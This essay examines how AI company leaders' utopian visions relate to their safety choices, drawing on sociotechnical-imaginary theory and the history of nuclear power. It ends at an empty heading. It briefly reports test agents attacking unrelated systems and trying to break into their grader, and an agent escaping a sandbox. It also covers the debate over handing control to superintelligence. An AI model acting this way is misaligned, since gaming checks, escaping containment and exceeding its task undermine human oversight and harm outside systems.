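# How utopian visions inside AI companies shape their safety choices

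## The futures that AI companies describe

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) also publish accounts of the future they expect it to bring. Their leaders describe a world in which AI has cured most diseases, made energy and expert advice cheap, and left people free to choose how they spend their days. These accounts are utopian visions, meaning descriptions of a future vastly better than the present, whether or not that future is realistic. The same leaders decide how much danger to accept from a new model and how soon to release it. Money and competition could push a company towards the same decisions as the visions would, so it is hard to establish whether the visions have any influence.

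Three American companies lead the field in late 2026. OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google makes Gemini at its laboratory Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, now leads Microsoft's AI division, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, later started a rival, xAI. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, has struggled to keep up with the leaders, as Fortune (2026) noted in a report on an essay by Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Chinese companies also build strong models, but their leaders do not write essays of this kind. The commentator Michael Parekh looked for some when he compared the leaders' texts in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (2026), and found none.

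These texts often use two terms for future systems. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Neither has an agreed test, and some leaders prefer their own standard. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described "powerful AI" that could prove unsolved mathematical theorems, write extremely good novels, direct experiments over the internet and work alone on a task for days or weeks. He set the required skill above that of the most capable humans, so his term is closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

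Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a model on examples and rewards rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the model can learn to earn rewards in ways nobody wanted. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a case from that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's test agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

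A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a specified level of danger. For instance, if tests show that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the rules may require extra safeguards before release. The company writes these rules itself and can change them.

### What the leaders promise, and by when

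Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words, on his own website on 23 September 2024. In it he promised that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now", which Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, reads as more a moral claim than a forecast. He also forecast that superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away, and Morris (2024) put this in a headline, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. The phrase is imprecise, since two thousand days from publication end in March 2030 and four thousand in September 2035. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted Altman's closing concession that the future he described would not be "an entirely positive story", along with a reply from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, who called the essay a sales pitch.

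Nine months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman gave dates for his forecasts. (The singularity is the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for people to foresee what follows.) He thought systems that "can figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, and robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With both, and good governance, he thought people could in theory have anything else.

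Sam Altman's reasoning rests on feedback loops. AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement once it goes far enough that each generation of systems builds the next. Robots also build more robots, which build chip factories and data centres. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to then fall towards the cost of the electricity that runs it, until it becomes "too cheap to meter", a slogan from the early years of nuclear power.

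Altman's forecast for 2026 has come true. AI systems produced major new results in mathematics that year, and these have convinced many insiders that superintelligence is close. This should count in his favour against the charge that he is merely selling. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the forecast, since abundant energy also depends on power stations, building permits and public consent.

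Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is ten times as long as *The Intelligence Age* and more careful about how AI would bring about the future it describes. Its central estimate is that AI could compress the progress human biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10, a tenfold acceleration. Amodei did not go higher because experiments on cells, animals and patients take time however clever the experimenter is. He inferred from this estimate that most diseases could be defeated and the human lifespan doubled. He also hoped for what he called an "eternal 1991", a world in which liberal democracy has prevailed over authoritarian rule for good.

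In 2024, Amodei counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In September 2026 he wrote, with no starting condition, that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which, read literally, means between 2031 and 2036. He may simply believe that powerful AI has arrived or nearly arrived. He also gave personal reasons for urgency. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

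Zuckerberg's vision focuses more on daily life. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that the rest of the decade would probably be the decisive period for the technology. He gave a fuller account in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. Within "the next few years", he wrote, people will be able to use superintelligence to invent things, start businesses and improve their health. He predicted that everyone will have a tutor with a doctorate in every subject and a personal agent (a program that acts on its owner's behalf) working around the clock. As an example, he said his own agent plans his daughter's baking recipes and shops for them. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects that "much sooner". He also predicts more employment over time, while Altman expects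 "whole classes of jobs going away".

The other three leaders have made their promises mostly in interviews and shorter statements. Hassabis said on American television in April 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade, and he has since said that humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity". Musk has long predicted that AI and robots will make work optional and give everyone a high income. In November 2025, Suleyman adopted "humanist superintelligence" as Microsoft's aim, meaning very capable systems that stay within limits and serve people in fields such as medicine and clean energy. All these men give similar dates, and Parekh found that every American leader who gave a timeline put it within a decade.

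### Who is to benefit

All of these visions are meant to benefit everyone. The leaders disagree about what that would require, and their disagreement affects what they mean by alignment.

Altman proposes first solving alignment, so that AI systems reliably act "towards what we collectively really want over the long-term", and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, whose algorithm is very good at keeping people scrolling but does so by overriding their long-term preferences.

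Zuckerberg thinks a single superintelligence could not be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict and it would have to put some of them above others. He therefore defines alignment as an agent sharing its user's goals, within legal and safety boundaries, and relies on wide distribution for safety. He argues that courts would become less fair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are today if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to computer security, since a capable AI can both find and fix a system's vulnerabilities.

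The lawyer example works because a court gives both sides a turn. Biology is a harder case, since one person with a pathogen could harm a great many people before any defence was ready. Zuckerberg does treat biology separately, calling for humility and for tighter control of physical materials. He also claims that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, the industry "will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This is a second weakness, because billions of people also use social media feeds, and if Altman is right about those, mass adoption is poor evidence that a product serves its users.

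Amodei is concerned less with who holds the technology than with who gains from it, and he pays much attention to poor countries and people under authoritarian governments. He wants democracies to stay ahead. His essay also briefly discusses how people might get an income once AI does most of the work, and one of the arrangements he imagined troubled him two years later.

Each vision suits its author's business. Zuckerberg contrasts Meta's personal agents with the work of rival laboratories that build mainly for companies and governments, and warns that if those laboratories lead, institutions will gain power over individuals. Critics dispute that his version would protect individuals either. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause on advanced AI, told reporters in an account carried by Fortune that Meta's path was one of "human replacement and disempowerment".

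### Who stays in charge

A disagreement over control that became public in November 2026 showed that AI company leaders do not share one idea of a good future. Some people in the industry think a world that AI runs well would be a good one, while others would consider it a failure.

In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He called this a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his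 own. By then the writer Ruxandra Teslo had met the same resignation in an employee of a large AI company, whom she quoted in *Handing over humanity* (2026). The employee expected a benevolent AI to rule over humanity. He did not prefer that outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence exists, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die.

On 25 November, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, framed the matter as a dispute between companies. Citing unnamed sources, it reported that many people inside Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. In Mills's account, they reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical. Supporters argue, for example, that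 if statistics show driverless cars are safer, people should drive less. Critics answer that each such step makes the next one easier, until people have forfeited their free will.

The car example is weaker than the people who use it suggest, because the passenger in a driverless car still chooses the destination. Amodei made a similar distinction in a long post that day. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes him as writing that letting AI govern society would be "a terrible idea". He treated letting AI finish a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug or writing software, as a separate question, on which his view was mixed. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that he compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently,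 speed would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

Altman had already rejected a gradual handover of society's future at a conference that month, also calling it a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay" with one. Musk, by contrast, repeated his old view that people will become "like pet Labradors" beside superintelligence, though he also backs technology that would join human brains to computers to keep people competitive. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quoted Amodei's complaint that some of his competitors repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Suleyman, who runs a competing division at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. All of these executives had commercial reasons to care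 how their positions looked. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time the week before, and some AI leaders privately feared that talk of a handover would feed a growing public backlash.

Most of the remarks by Amodei that Mills collected concern tasks. Amodei said in 2024 that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to the humans in them, and in February 2026 that society would want to "turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. He also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. One passage is harder to fit to his distinction. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he imagined, as one possible economy, AI systems that distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans, a judgement derived from human values. Distributing resources is a large part of governing, but he offered this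 as a possibility, not a plan, and wrote it two years before the denial.

Mills also cited an old company slide, made public through a court case, that summed up the better world Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", the box being whatever keeps a superintelligence confined. The slide is the most quotable piece of evidence but also the weakest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz traced it to a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's safety framework and doubted that the company had fully approved it. He called the Axios framing uncharitable in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) and found Amodei's denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Connor Williams disagreed the next day, arguing in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have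 been much more explicit. Mowshowitz and Williams can both be partly right, because Amodei's position may differ from the common opinion among his staff, and Axios's sources spoke mainly about the staff.

Mowshowitz wrote that most of the AI companies' leaders know that people do not want a handover, but that none of them has a better plan, short of not building superintelligence at all. Zuckerberg's essay partly supports this. He wants individuals to direct AI, but he accepts that any laboratory will fall behind if it denies its AI a substantial share of computing power for improving itself, and he says that a self-improving AI is by definition "directing and advancing its own goals". He proposes keeping the significant majority of computing power working on people's goals, so that they outweigh the self-improving systems. This depends on several competing companies doing the same, and he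 does not explain what would make them do so.

OpenAI's newest statement has a similar gap. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that human empowerment is both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should lie or who would check that companies complied.

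### The safety choices at stake

If visions like these matter to safety, they should affect what the companies do. One possible effect is on risk tolerance, the largest probability of serious harm that a person or company accepts for an expected benefit. Companies seldom state this probability, so observers usually have to infer it from what the companies release and on what conditions. In August 2026, for example, Meta announced that it would resume releasing some open models, which anyone can download and the company cannot take back. Zuckerberg proposed adjusting the approach to biological risk if harmful examples begin to emerge.

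Deployment pace is how fast a company trains more capable models and puts them into use, inside or outside the company. Internal use counts because a model can speed up research or escape its test environment long before any customer sees it. OpenAI slowed its pace in September 2026 by pausing training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment.

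Companies also choose whether to plan for the possibility that a good outcome won't happen. Whether most diseases are cured, or wealth is distributed fairly, depends on what people choose to do. A leader can say so in an essay and still run the company as though success were assured, so evidence that a company takes failure seriously has to come from arrangements that place demands on the company and would be pointless if nothing could go wrong. Anthropic made such an arrangement in September 2026, when it committed to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.

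## What a sociotechnical imaginary is

A chief executive's essay shows what one person chose to publish. To influence how a company treats danger, a vision has to last, and it has to reach the people who set budgets, run tests and approve releases. Scholars of science and technology studies, which examines how research and society shape each other, call visions that have spread and lasted in this way sociotechnical imaginaries.

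### How the definition changed

Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard developed the concept with Sang-Hyun Kim of Hanyang University in South Korea. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, their proposal with Sperling for a research project that ran from 2007 to 2009, gives an early version. It defines imaginaries as "imagined forms of social life and social order" that centre on carrying out new scientific or technological projects. The three planned to compare the United States, South Korea and Germany. The first published article, *Containing the Atom* (2009), defined imaginaries only in terms of nation-specific goals and projects, as Rudek notes in *Capturing the invisible* (2021).

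Most scholars now quote a definition from 2015, when Jasanoff and Kim published a book of case studies. Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff* recounts that Jasanoff used her opening chapter to extend the concept to smaller groups, such as corporations and social movements. She redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". She added that these visions draw on shared ideas of how people could live together, and that these ideas support the advances in science and technology that would make such a life possible.

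The concept applies to AI companies only because of this change. Under the 2009 definition, the United States could have an imaginary of AI but OpenAI could not. The later definition includes companies, and *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2015) has a chapter on the agricultural company Syngenta. The wider definition is also easier to satisfy, since a few thousand employees who applied to work on the same project will agree about the future more readily than a nation will.

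### What would count as evidence

"Collectively held" means that people other than the author believe in the vision, preferably including some who gain nothing by repeating it. Interviews, surveys and internal documents can show this. Jasanoff and her co-authors cite the case of Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated South Korean cloning scientist who was found to have fabricated his results. In a poll afterwards, nearly 70 per cent of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the home-grown technology to clone human embryos. Jasanoff and her colleagues took this as a sign that people saw the research as part of the nation's economic future. One poll about one scandal is thin evidence, but it covers more people than the scientists and ministers who had promoted the work. The leaders of the AI companies agree about medicine and abundance but disagree about whether AI should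 govern, so a collective vision there would cover only part of what the essays describe.

A vision is "institutionally stabilized" once an organisation has built it into things that outlast any speaker, such as laws, budgets, charters and routine procedures. OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. After it ran its first television advertisement, during the Super Bowl, *Introducing the Intelligence Age* explained the advertisement's purpose under a title borrowed from Altman's essay. OpenAI's Strategic Futures team later gave its blog the same name. But Ball, in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, wrote that posts there represent only their authors' views. He also tied Altman's phrase to a worry by asking the team to work on how a free society can protect individual rights once AI transforms it. Better evidence of stabilization would be a rule or budget that follows from the vision and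 that the company keeps when it becomes expensive.

AI companies most easily meet the requirement that a vision be "publicly performed". Their advertisements, product launches and essays all present a future to the public. A private strategy memo would not meet this requirement, even if every employee believed it. But public performance is poor evidence of belief, because people can present a vision they privately doubt.

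"Desirable" means that those who hold the vision think society ought to bring it about, and their moral language is the evidence for this. Others may dislike the same future. Jasanoff and Kim also count visions of resisting an undesirable future as sociotechnical imaginaries, and their book has a chapter on how Austria formed part of its identity by keeping technologies out.

### Forecasts, hype, mission statements and ideologies

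A forecast concerns what will happen, whether or not anyone wants it, and it is wrong if the event hasn't occurred by the predicted date. People can hold on to a vision after that date passes. On the day Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, he told an interviewer that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was "not a literal statement, but it's a nice aspiration", according to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024). Someone with that aspiration can keep it even if AI stays expensive, while someone who had forecast a low price would have to admit a mistake.

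Hype is exaggeration used to win attention or money. Jasanoff and Kim, quoted by Rudek, distinguish imaginaries from "mere ideas and fashions" by their durability, so we can only tell an imaginary from hype over time. When Altman's essay appeared, OpenAI was reportedly about to raise about $6 billion at a valuation of about $150 billion, so he had an obvious reason to talk up the future. He was making much the same promises nine months later, which suggests they were more lasting than a sales pitch for one funding round. But a company that keeps needing capital also has a reason to keep making such promises.

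An imaginary is vaguer than a mission statement and harder to change, because much of it consists of unwritten assumptions. A mission statement is an official text that a board can quickly rewrite. Jasanoff's Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society similarly describes policy agendas as more explicit, more goal-directed and more politically accountable than imaginaries. A mission statement may express an imaginary that the staff share, or the staff may ignore the statement.

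Sociotechnical imaginaries are hardest to distinguish from ideologies. An ideology, such as liberalism or nationalism, is a general set of beliefs about how to organise society and who should hold power, and it needs no particular technology. An imaginary ties a social order to a technical project, so people with opposed ideologies can share one, and a single ideology can support several. In practice the two often appear together. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) combines free-market beliefs that are much older than AI with a future of technological abundance, and the two are hard to separate in the text.

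### Promises that help to fulfil themselves

The sociology of expectations studies a smaller unit, the individual promise. The sociologist Harro van Lente worked on it in the early 1990s and set it out in a 2006 article with Mads Borup and two others. In Barkett's summary, a promising technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. When a developer uses that support to achieve part of what it promised, its next, larger promise is easier to believe.

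Altman has described the growth of his own field in nearly these terms. Deep learning, the technique behind current AI, "got predictably better with scale, and we dedicated increasing resources to it", he wrote in an essay that the technology writer Siegler quotes in *An AI Call to Arms*. Altman also asked for more resources, warning that without enough chips and energy, AI would become something that "wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. Siegler thought Altman's essay was mainly an appeal to governments, timed for that week's debate at the United Nations.

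The loop can break when money flows to a technique that does not work and disappointed investors leave. It also does not require anyone to share an ideal, since an investor who cares only about returns contributes as much as one who hopes to end disease. The sociology of expectations is therefore compatible with the view that money drives the companies' decisions. An imaginary has to do more, such as persuade people that the project serves a public good.

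Stephen Hilgartner, another scholar of science and technology, coined the term "vanguard vision" for a future that a small group close to a technology promotes but society has not yet adopted. The group claims the authority to say which futures are possible, which are desirable and which to avoid. Some vanguard visions spread until institutions depend on them, while others disappear when their promoters do.

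### Is a chief executive's essay an imaginary?

The essays by Altman and Amodei are public, and both men present the futures in them as good. But neither essay alone can show that a group holds the vision or that an institution has stabilized it. *Imagination in Science and Technology*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, gives another reason to doubt that these visions are sociotechnical imaginaries. It notes that scholars use a different word, "technoscientific", for the collective visions of scientists and engineers. Although Altman and Amodei address all of humanity, their choice of audience doesn't show that others share their visions. The essays are therefore best classed as vanguard visions. They may also express an imaginary that already exists inside each company, but only evidence from inside could establish that.

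Barkett, who compared the two essays in detail, takes a similar position, calling them attempts to project an imaginary that is still forming. He used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how an author's wording supports a claim to authority. The two texts suited a comparison because they belong to the same genre, appeared within weeks of each other and came from rival companies with different reputations on risk. Barkett found four features that the essays share, and shared features are hard to attribute to one man's temperament.

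He calls one of them self-exemption, in which the author rejects the role of prophet but still predicts the future like one. Amodei objects to company leaders who talk like a prophet leading people to salvation, then predicts the defeat of most diseases. Altman briefly concedes that the story will not be entirely positive before returning to the "tremendous" upside.

"Teleological naturalization" means presenting AI as the next stage of history, even though particular companies and investors decided to build it. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an Intelligence Age, which he places at the end of a "path". Amodei argues that ordinary moral intuitions were already leading humanity towards democracy and that AI offers a quicker way there.

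Barkett uses "qualified acknowledgment" to mean admitting a danger without letting it affect the argument. For instance, Altman brings up job losses, then says that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.

Finally, "implicit indispensability" makes a company seem necessary without advertising it. The word "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company, and the company's research programme looks like the answer to humanity's problems. The essays mention no other way to solve them. The writers' closeness to the technology lends weight to their predictions, and because they say that delay would hurt the sick and the poor, critics have to justify themselves. Barkett adds that people in poor countries appear in both essays as beneficiaries and never as people who help decide what to build.

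Some of Barkett's account does not match the essays. Barkett attributes the phrases "quasi-religious" and "maybe 1000x" to Amodei, but neither is in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The first is close enough, since Amodei did warn against seeing technical goals "in essentially religious terms". The second matters more, because Barkett uses it to argue that Amodei's estimates range from a tenfold to a thousandfold acceleration and so cannot come from a real calculation. Amodei's highest figure was 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, an acceleration of 100 to 200 times, and he said only that he was open to it. Barkett's quotation also omits qualifications of the kind that Barkett says have no effect. It leaves out Amodei's reason for caution, that experiments take time, and stops just before he says he is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year.

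Barkett also treats the "eternal 1991" as a promise of democracy's permanent victory. Amodei, however, wrote that his strategy "could optimistically lead to" such a world, and that the triumph of liberal democracy was "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Barkett says neither essay mentions the commercial side of AI, but Amodei attributes its development to "powerful market forces". Barkett also says Altman makes a single concession to risk. The passages in Siegler contain others, including the warning about wars and a call to start work on "minimizing its harms". Barkett complains that the words "deep learning worked" hide the money and choices behind the technology, but Altman's next sentence mentions the increasing resources devoted to it.

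Barkett's findings of self-exemption and inevitability are both well supported, provided the second is limited to the technology and not the result. Amodei wrote that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable unless the risks "derail everything", which supports the finding better than the lines Barkett chose. In the same paragraph, he wrote that the risks are not predetermined. The weakest finding is that concessions have no effect on the argument. By Barkett's own test, a concession has an effect if it narrows later claims, and several of Amodei's do. He is confident about medicine but less so about economic growth, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy or peace.

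Barkett infers from the similarities that the companies' position pushes their leaders towards this way of writing. He allows that imitation or shared market pressures may explain some of the similarities. They may explain a good deal, since Amodei worked at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic and published his essay after Altman's. Shared reading may also play a part. Axios noted that many AI enthusiasts cite Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which technology has freed people from want, and Amodei discusses one of them near the end of his essay. Two essays are too few to separate these causes. Barkett's reasoning also has a gap, because he argues that an imaginary constrains even its producers once it has institutional backing, but says elsewhere that he has not shown these visions to be stable in that way.

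Barkett considers the objection that the essays are simply signals to investors and regulators. He answers that a company's interests are not fixed beforehand. A chief executive who writes as the steward of humanity's future helps to create that role, and then acquires the interests that go with it. This could be true, but both accounts predict the same sentences, so we cannot tell which is right by reading the essays closely. Barkett acknowledges that his method does not show whether readers were persuaded. He also did not examine what the companies did, so his paper does not show whether the rhetoric affected any safety test or release.

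### National strategies and manifestos

Governments publish visions of AI too. In 2022 Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), they found that all four governments present AI as inevitable and disruptive, place it in a long history of technical progress, and conclude that an uncertain future calls for state leadership. The cultural, political and economic parts of the vision differ between countries, which leads them to take different paths. The loop of expectations operates here too, partly with public money. Bareis and Katzenbach describe a "lock-in" effect, in which governments are under pressure to show returns on past spending and fulfil earlier promises.

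The comparison weakens Barkett's explanation, since if four governments use the language of inevitability, an AI company's special position cannot be the only source of that language. National strategies are also closer to institutional stabilization than an essay is, because a state can assign budgets and agencies to them, although a strategy document does not prove that the state spent the money.

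Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos, one from each of three camps in the debate over AI risk. For each text, they asked what future its writers want, whom they expect to win and lose, how they fit AI into the history of technology, and how much they think people can still influence the outcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence could wipe out humanity, wants an international effort to halt or strictly control its development. Andreessen wants faster growth and sees regulators as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms such as surveillance and bias, wants technology that serves marginalised communities, and holds that people may refuse a harmful system even if it can be built.

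Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each camp treats AI's path as predetermined and so narrows the choices that governments consider. Two of their cases don't fit this conclusion well. One camp asks for a halt, which would make no sense if people could not stop AI, and Oldenburg and Papyshev report that the Distributed AI Research Institute does not regard AI as inevitable. They also examine just one text per camp, which is a small sample, and say only that such narratives could enter policy. A study they cite by the political scientist Onur Bakiner gives a better idea of who holds which vision. He analysed 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act and found that different stakeholder groups held conflicting imaginaries, and that stakeholders disagreed with lawmakers about how to regulate.

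### Vague boundaries and weak tests

These studies do not all use the term the same way. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe imaginaries as "rhetorical frames". The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society distinguishes imaginaries from problem frames and says they are not defined mainly by discourse, since they often involve the active use of state power and the management of dissent. On that view, reading manifestos or essays alone is not enough to identify an imaginary.

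In *The voyages of concepts*, Carrigan (2021) finds it very plausible that visions of technology are a dimension of social life, but he is less comfortable when researchers identify separate imaginaries within it. It is unclear, for example, whether Altman and Amodei share one imaginary or have two. Their accounts of abundance suggest one, but a scholar who started from their proposals for distributing power could well count two.

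Sergio Sismondo argued in a 2020 editorial that the concept has to be stable to be useful. Rudek took up the point in a review of 135 abstracts and 43 articles on energy, objecting that the definition does not explain how a vision comes to be collectively held, why one becomes dominant while others remain alternatives, or how to measure its performance. He still defends the concept. In his view, stability means that researchers agree on what they are studying, how and why, and they can still revise the definition. The Harvard programme takes a more relaxed view, saying on its questions-and-answers page that differences between theoretical concepts are "notoriously hard to define in principle". That is a reasonable defence of imprecise boundaries, but researchers still need to say beforehand what would count as the absence of an imaginary.

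The other main criticism is that causal explanations based on imaginaries can be circular, because a researcher can infer a vision from a policy document and then cite the vision to explain the policy. Jasanoff and Kim wrote in 2013 that imaginaries are "never strictly determinative of policy outcomes" but help to shape how societies respond to innovation. Bacchi (2022) quotes this passage in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR exploring connections* and points out that they also call imaginaries "forces" that impel social change. The weaker claim, that imaginaries help to shape responses, is more plausible but also harder to refute, because a policy that matches the vision counts as evidence for the claim, while one that doesn't can be attributed to other influences. Another difficulty is that a passage from the Harvard programme, quoted by the STEPS Centre, describes imaginaries as both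 "the ends of policy" and "instruments of legitimation", so the same vision can be a goal that officials pursue or a justification for what they had already decided.

Defenders answer that the concept was not meant to work like a variable in an experiment. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Methodological Pointers* recommends interpretive methods, because an imaginary combines people's intentions with technical systems and the habits of organisations. Comparing cases offers a stricter check. *Containing the Atom* compared the United States, where the state promised to contain a dangerous technology, with South Korea, where nuclear power stood for national development, and found very different responses to the same accidents. The countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the vision, but similar responses would have counted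 against the idea. A similar check on AI companies would need two with much the same investors and rivals but different visions. If both accepted the same dangers and released models at the same speed, their visions probably would not be driving those decisions.

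## Nuclear power

Jasanoff and Kim first applied the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary to nuclear power. In the 1950s governments promised that nuclear power would bring prosperity, then had to decide how safe reactors should be, how large to build them and who would pay if one failed. Historians have had decades to study those decisions, so nuclear power is a good test of whether a shared vision changes how people handle danger.

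### What the promoters promised

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations that "this greatest of destructive forces can be developed into a great boon". His programme, Atoms for Peace, offered other countries American help with civilian nuclear technology. The next year Congress ended the government's monopoly on the technology and made a commercial nuclear industry an urgent national goal. According to J. Samuel Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), an official history for today's American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), some officials expected fuel shortages by 1975. They worried more about losing prestige to other countries and handing the Soviet Union a propaganda victory, and they wanted to show that the atom could do as much good as harm. (Jasanoff and Kim's article has the same title as Walker's book.)

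Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that ran the American nuclear programme. In a 1954 speech to science writers, he said it was "not too much to expect" that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to great regional famines and, like Amodei seventy years later, a much longer human lifespan.

Defenders of the industry have argued that Strauss meant fusion, which remains experimental, and not fission, which powers every existing nuclear plant. In the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, reports that he found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest he meant fusion. Days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he replied that the day might be "close at hand". A year later he described fusion as a very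 distant prospect.

Power companies disliked Lewis Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter". The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Strauss had told his audience that a serious government body should not make predictions, and that he was making his as a private person. Wellock concludes that Strauss did predict a fission utopia but spoke only for himself.

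"Too cheap to meter" is therefore poor evidence of what the industry believed. Support was much wider for the more modest belief that civilian nuclear power was a public good and the country should have it soon. According to Walker, the public strongly favoured nuclear power in the early 1960s. The few experts who followed the subject thought a disastrous accident was possible but extremely unlikely, and they had no doubt that the benefits outweighed the risks. They worried more that the technology would fail commercially.

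### Two countries, the same accidents

Jasanoff and Kim use "containment" for the American vision of a state that keeps a dangerous technology under control. Engineers use the same word for the steel or concrete structure around a reactor. The South Korean vision, "atoms for development", had legal backing. A footnote in *Containing the Atom* quotes a constitutional article, added by President Park Chung Hee in 1972, that called for promoting science and technology to develop the national economy.

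In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year and rewrote its rules on training and emergency planning. American utilities then ordered no new reactors for almost thirty years. People living near the plant objected to restarting its undamaged reactor, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the NRC did not have to consider their psychological distress. In South Korea the accident was seen as a minor mechanical and electrical malfunction, though newspapers ran several articles on the safety of the country's own plants.

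The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material across Europe in April 1986. Defenders of American reactors could answer that the Soviet one lacked the kind of containment building used in the United States. In South Korea, opposition to nuclear power grew in the late 1980s, as the country was becoming a democracy. The safety of two planned reactors at Yŏnggwang became a major issue in the National Assembly in 1988, and the science ministry invited experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency to review them. But the government kept building reactors, and the country went from one running power reactor at the time of the Three Mile Island accident to twenty when Jasanoff and Kim published their article in 2009.

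Politics and geography might explain the difference between the two countries. South Korea was under authoritarian rule in 1979 and had almost no oil or gas, so its government had both the power and a strong reason to keep building reactors, regardless of its vision. Technology doesn't explain the difference, since South Korea's first reactor was an American design of the same general type as the one at Three Mile Island. That accident also can't be the main reason American orders stopped, because many scholars date the industry's decline there to the late 1960s and early 1970s, as *Uranium Triangle* (2022) points out. Jasanoff and Kim's evidence is stronger on how officials interpreted the accidents than on how many reactors each country built.

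Not all South Koreans shared the national vision. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries*, a study of a 2003–2005 dispute over a nuclear waste repository in the rural town of Buan, found that residents had their own ideas of a good society, which never spread to the rest of the country.

### One agency to promote and regulate

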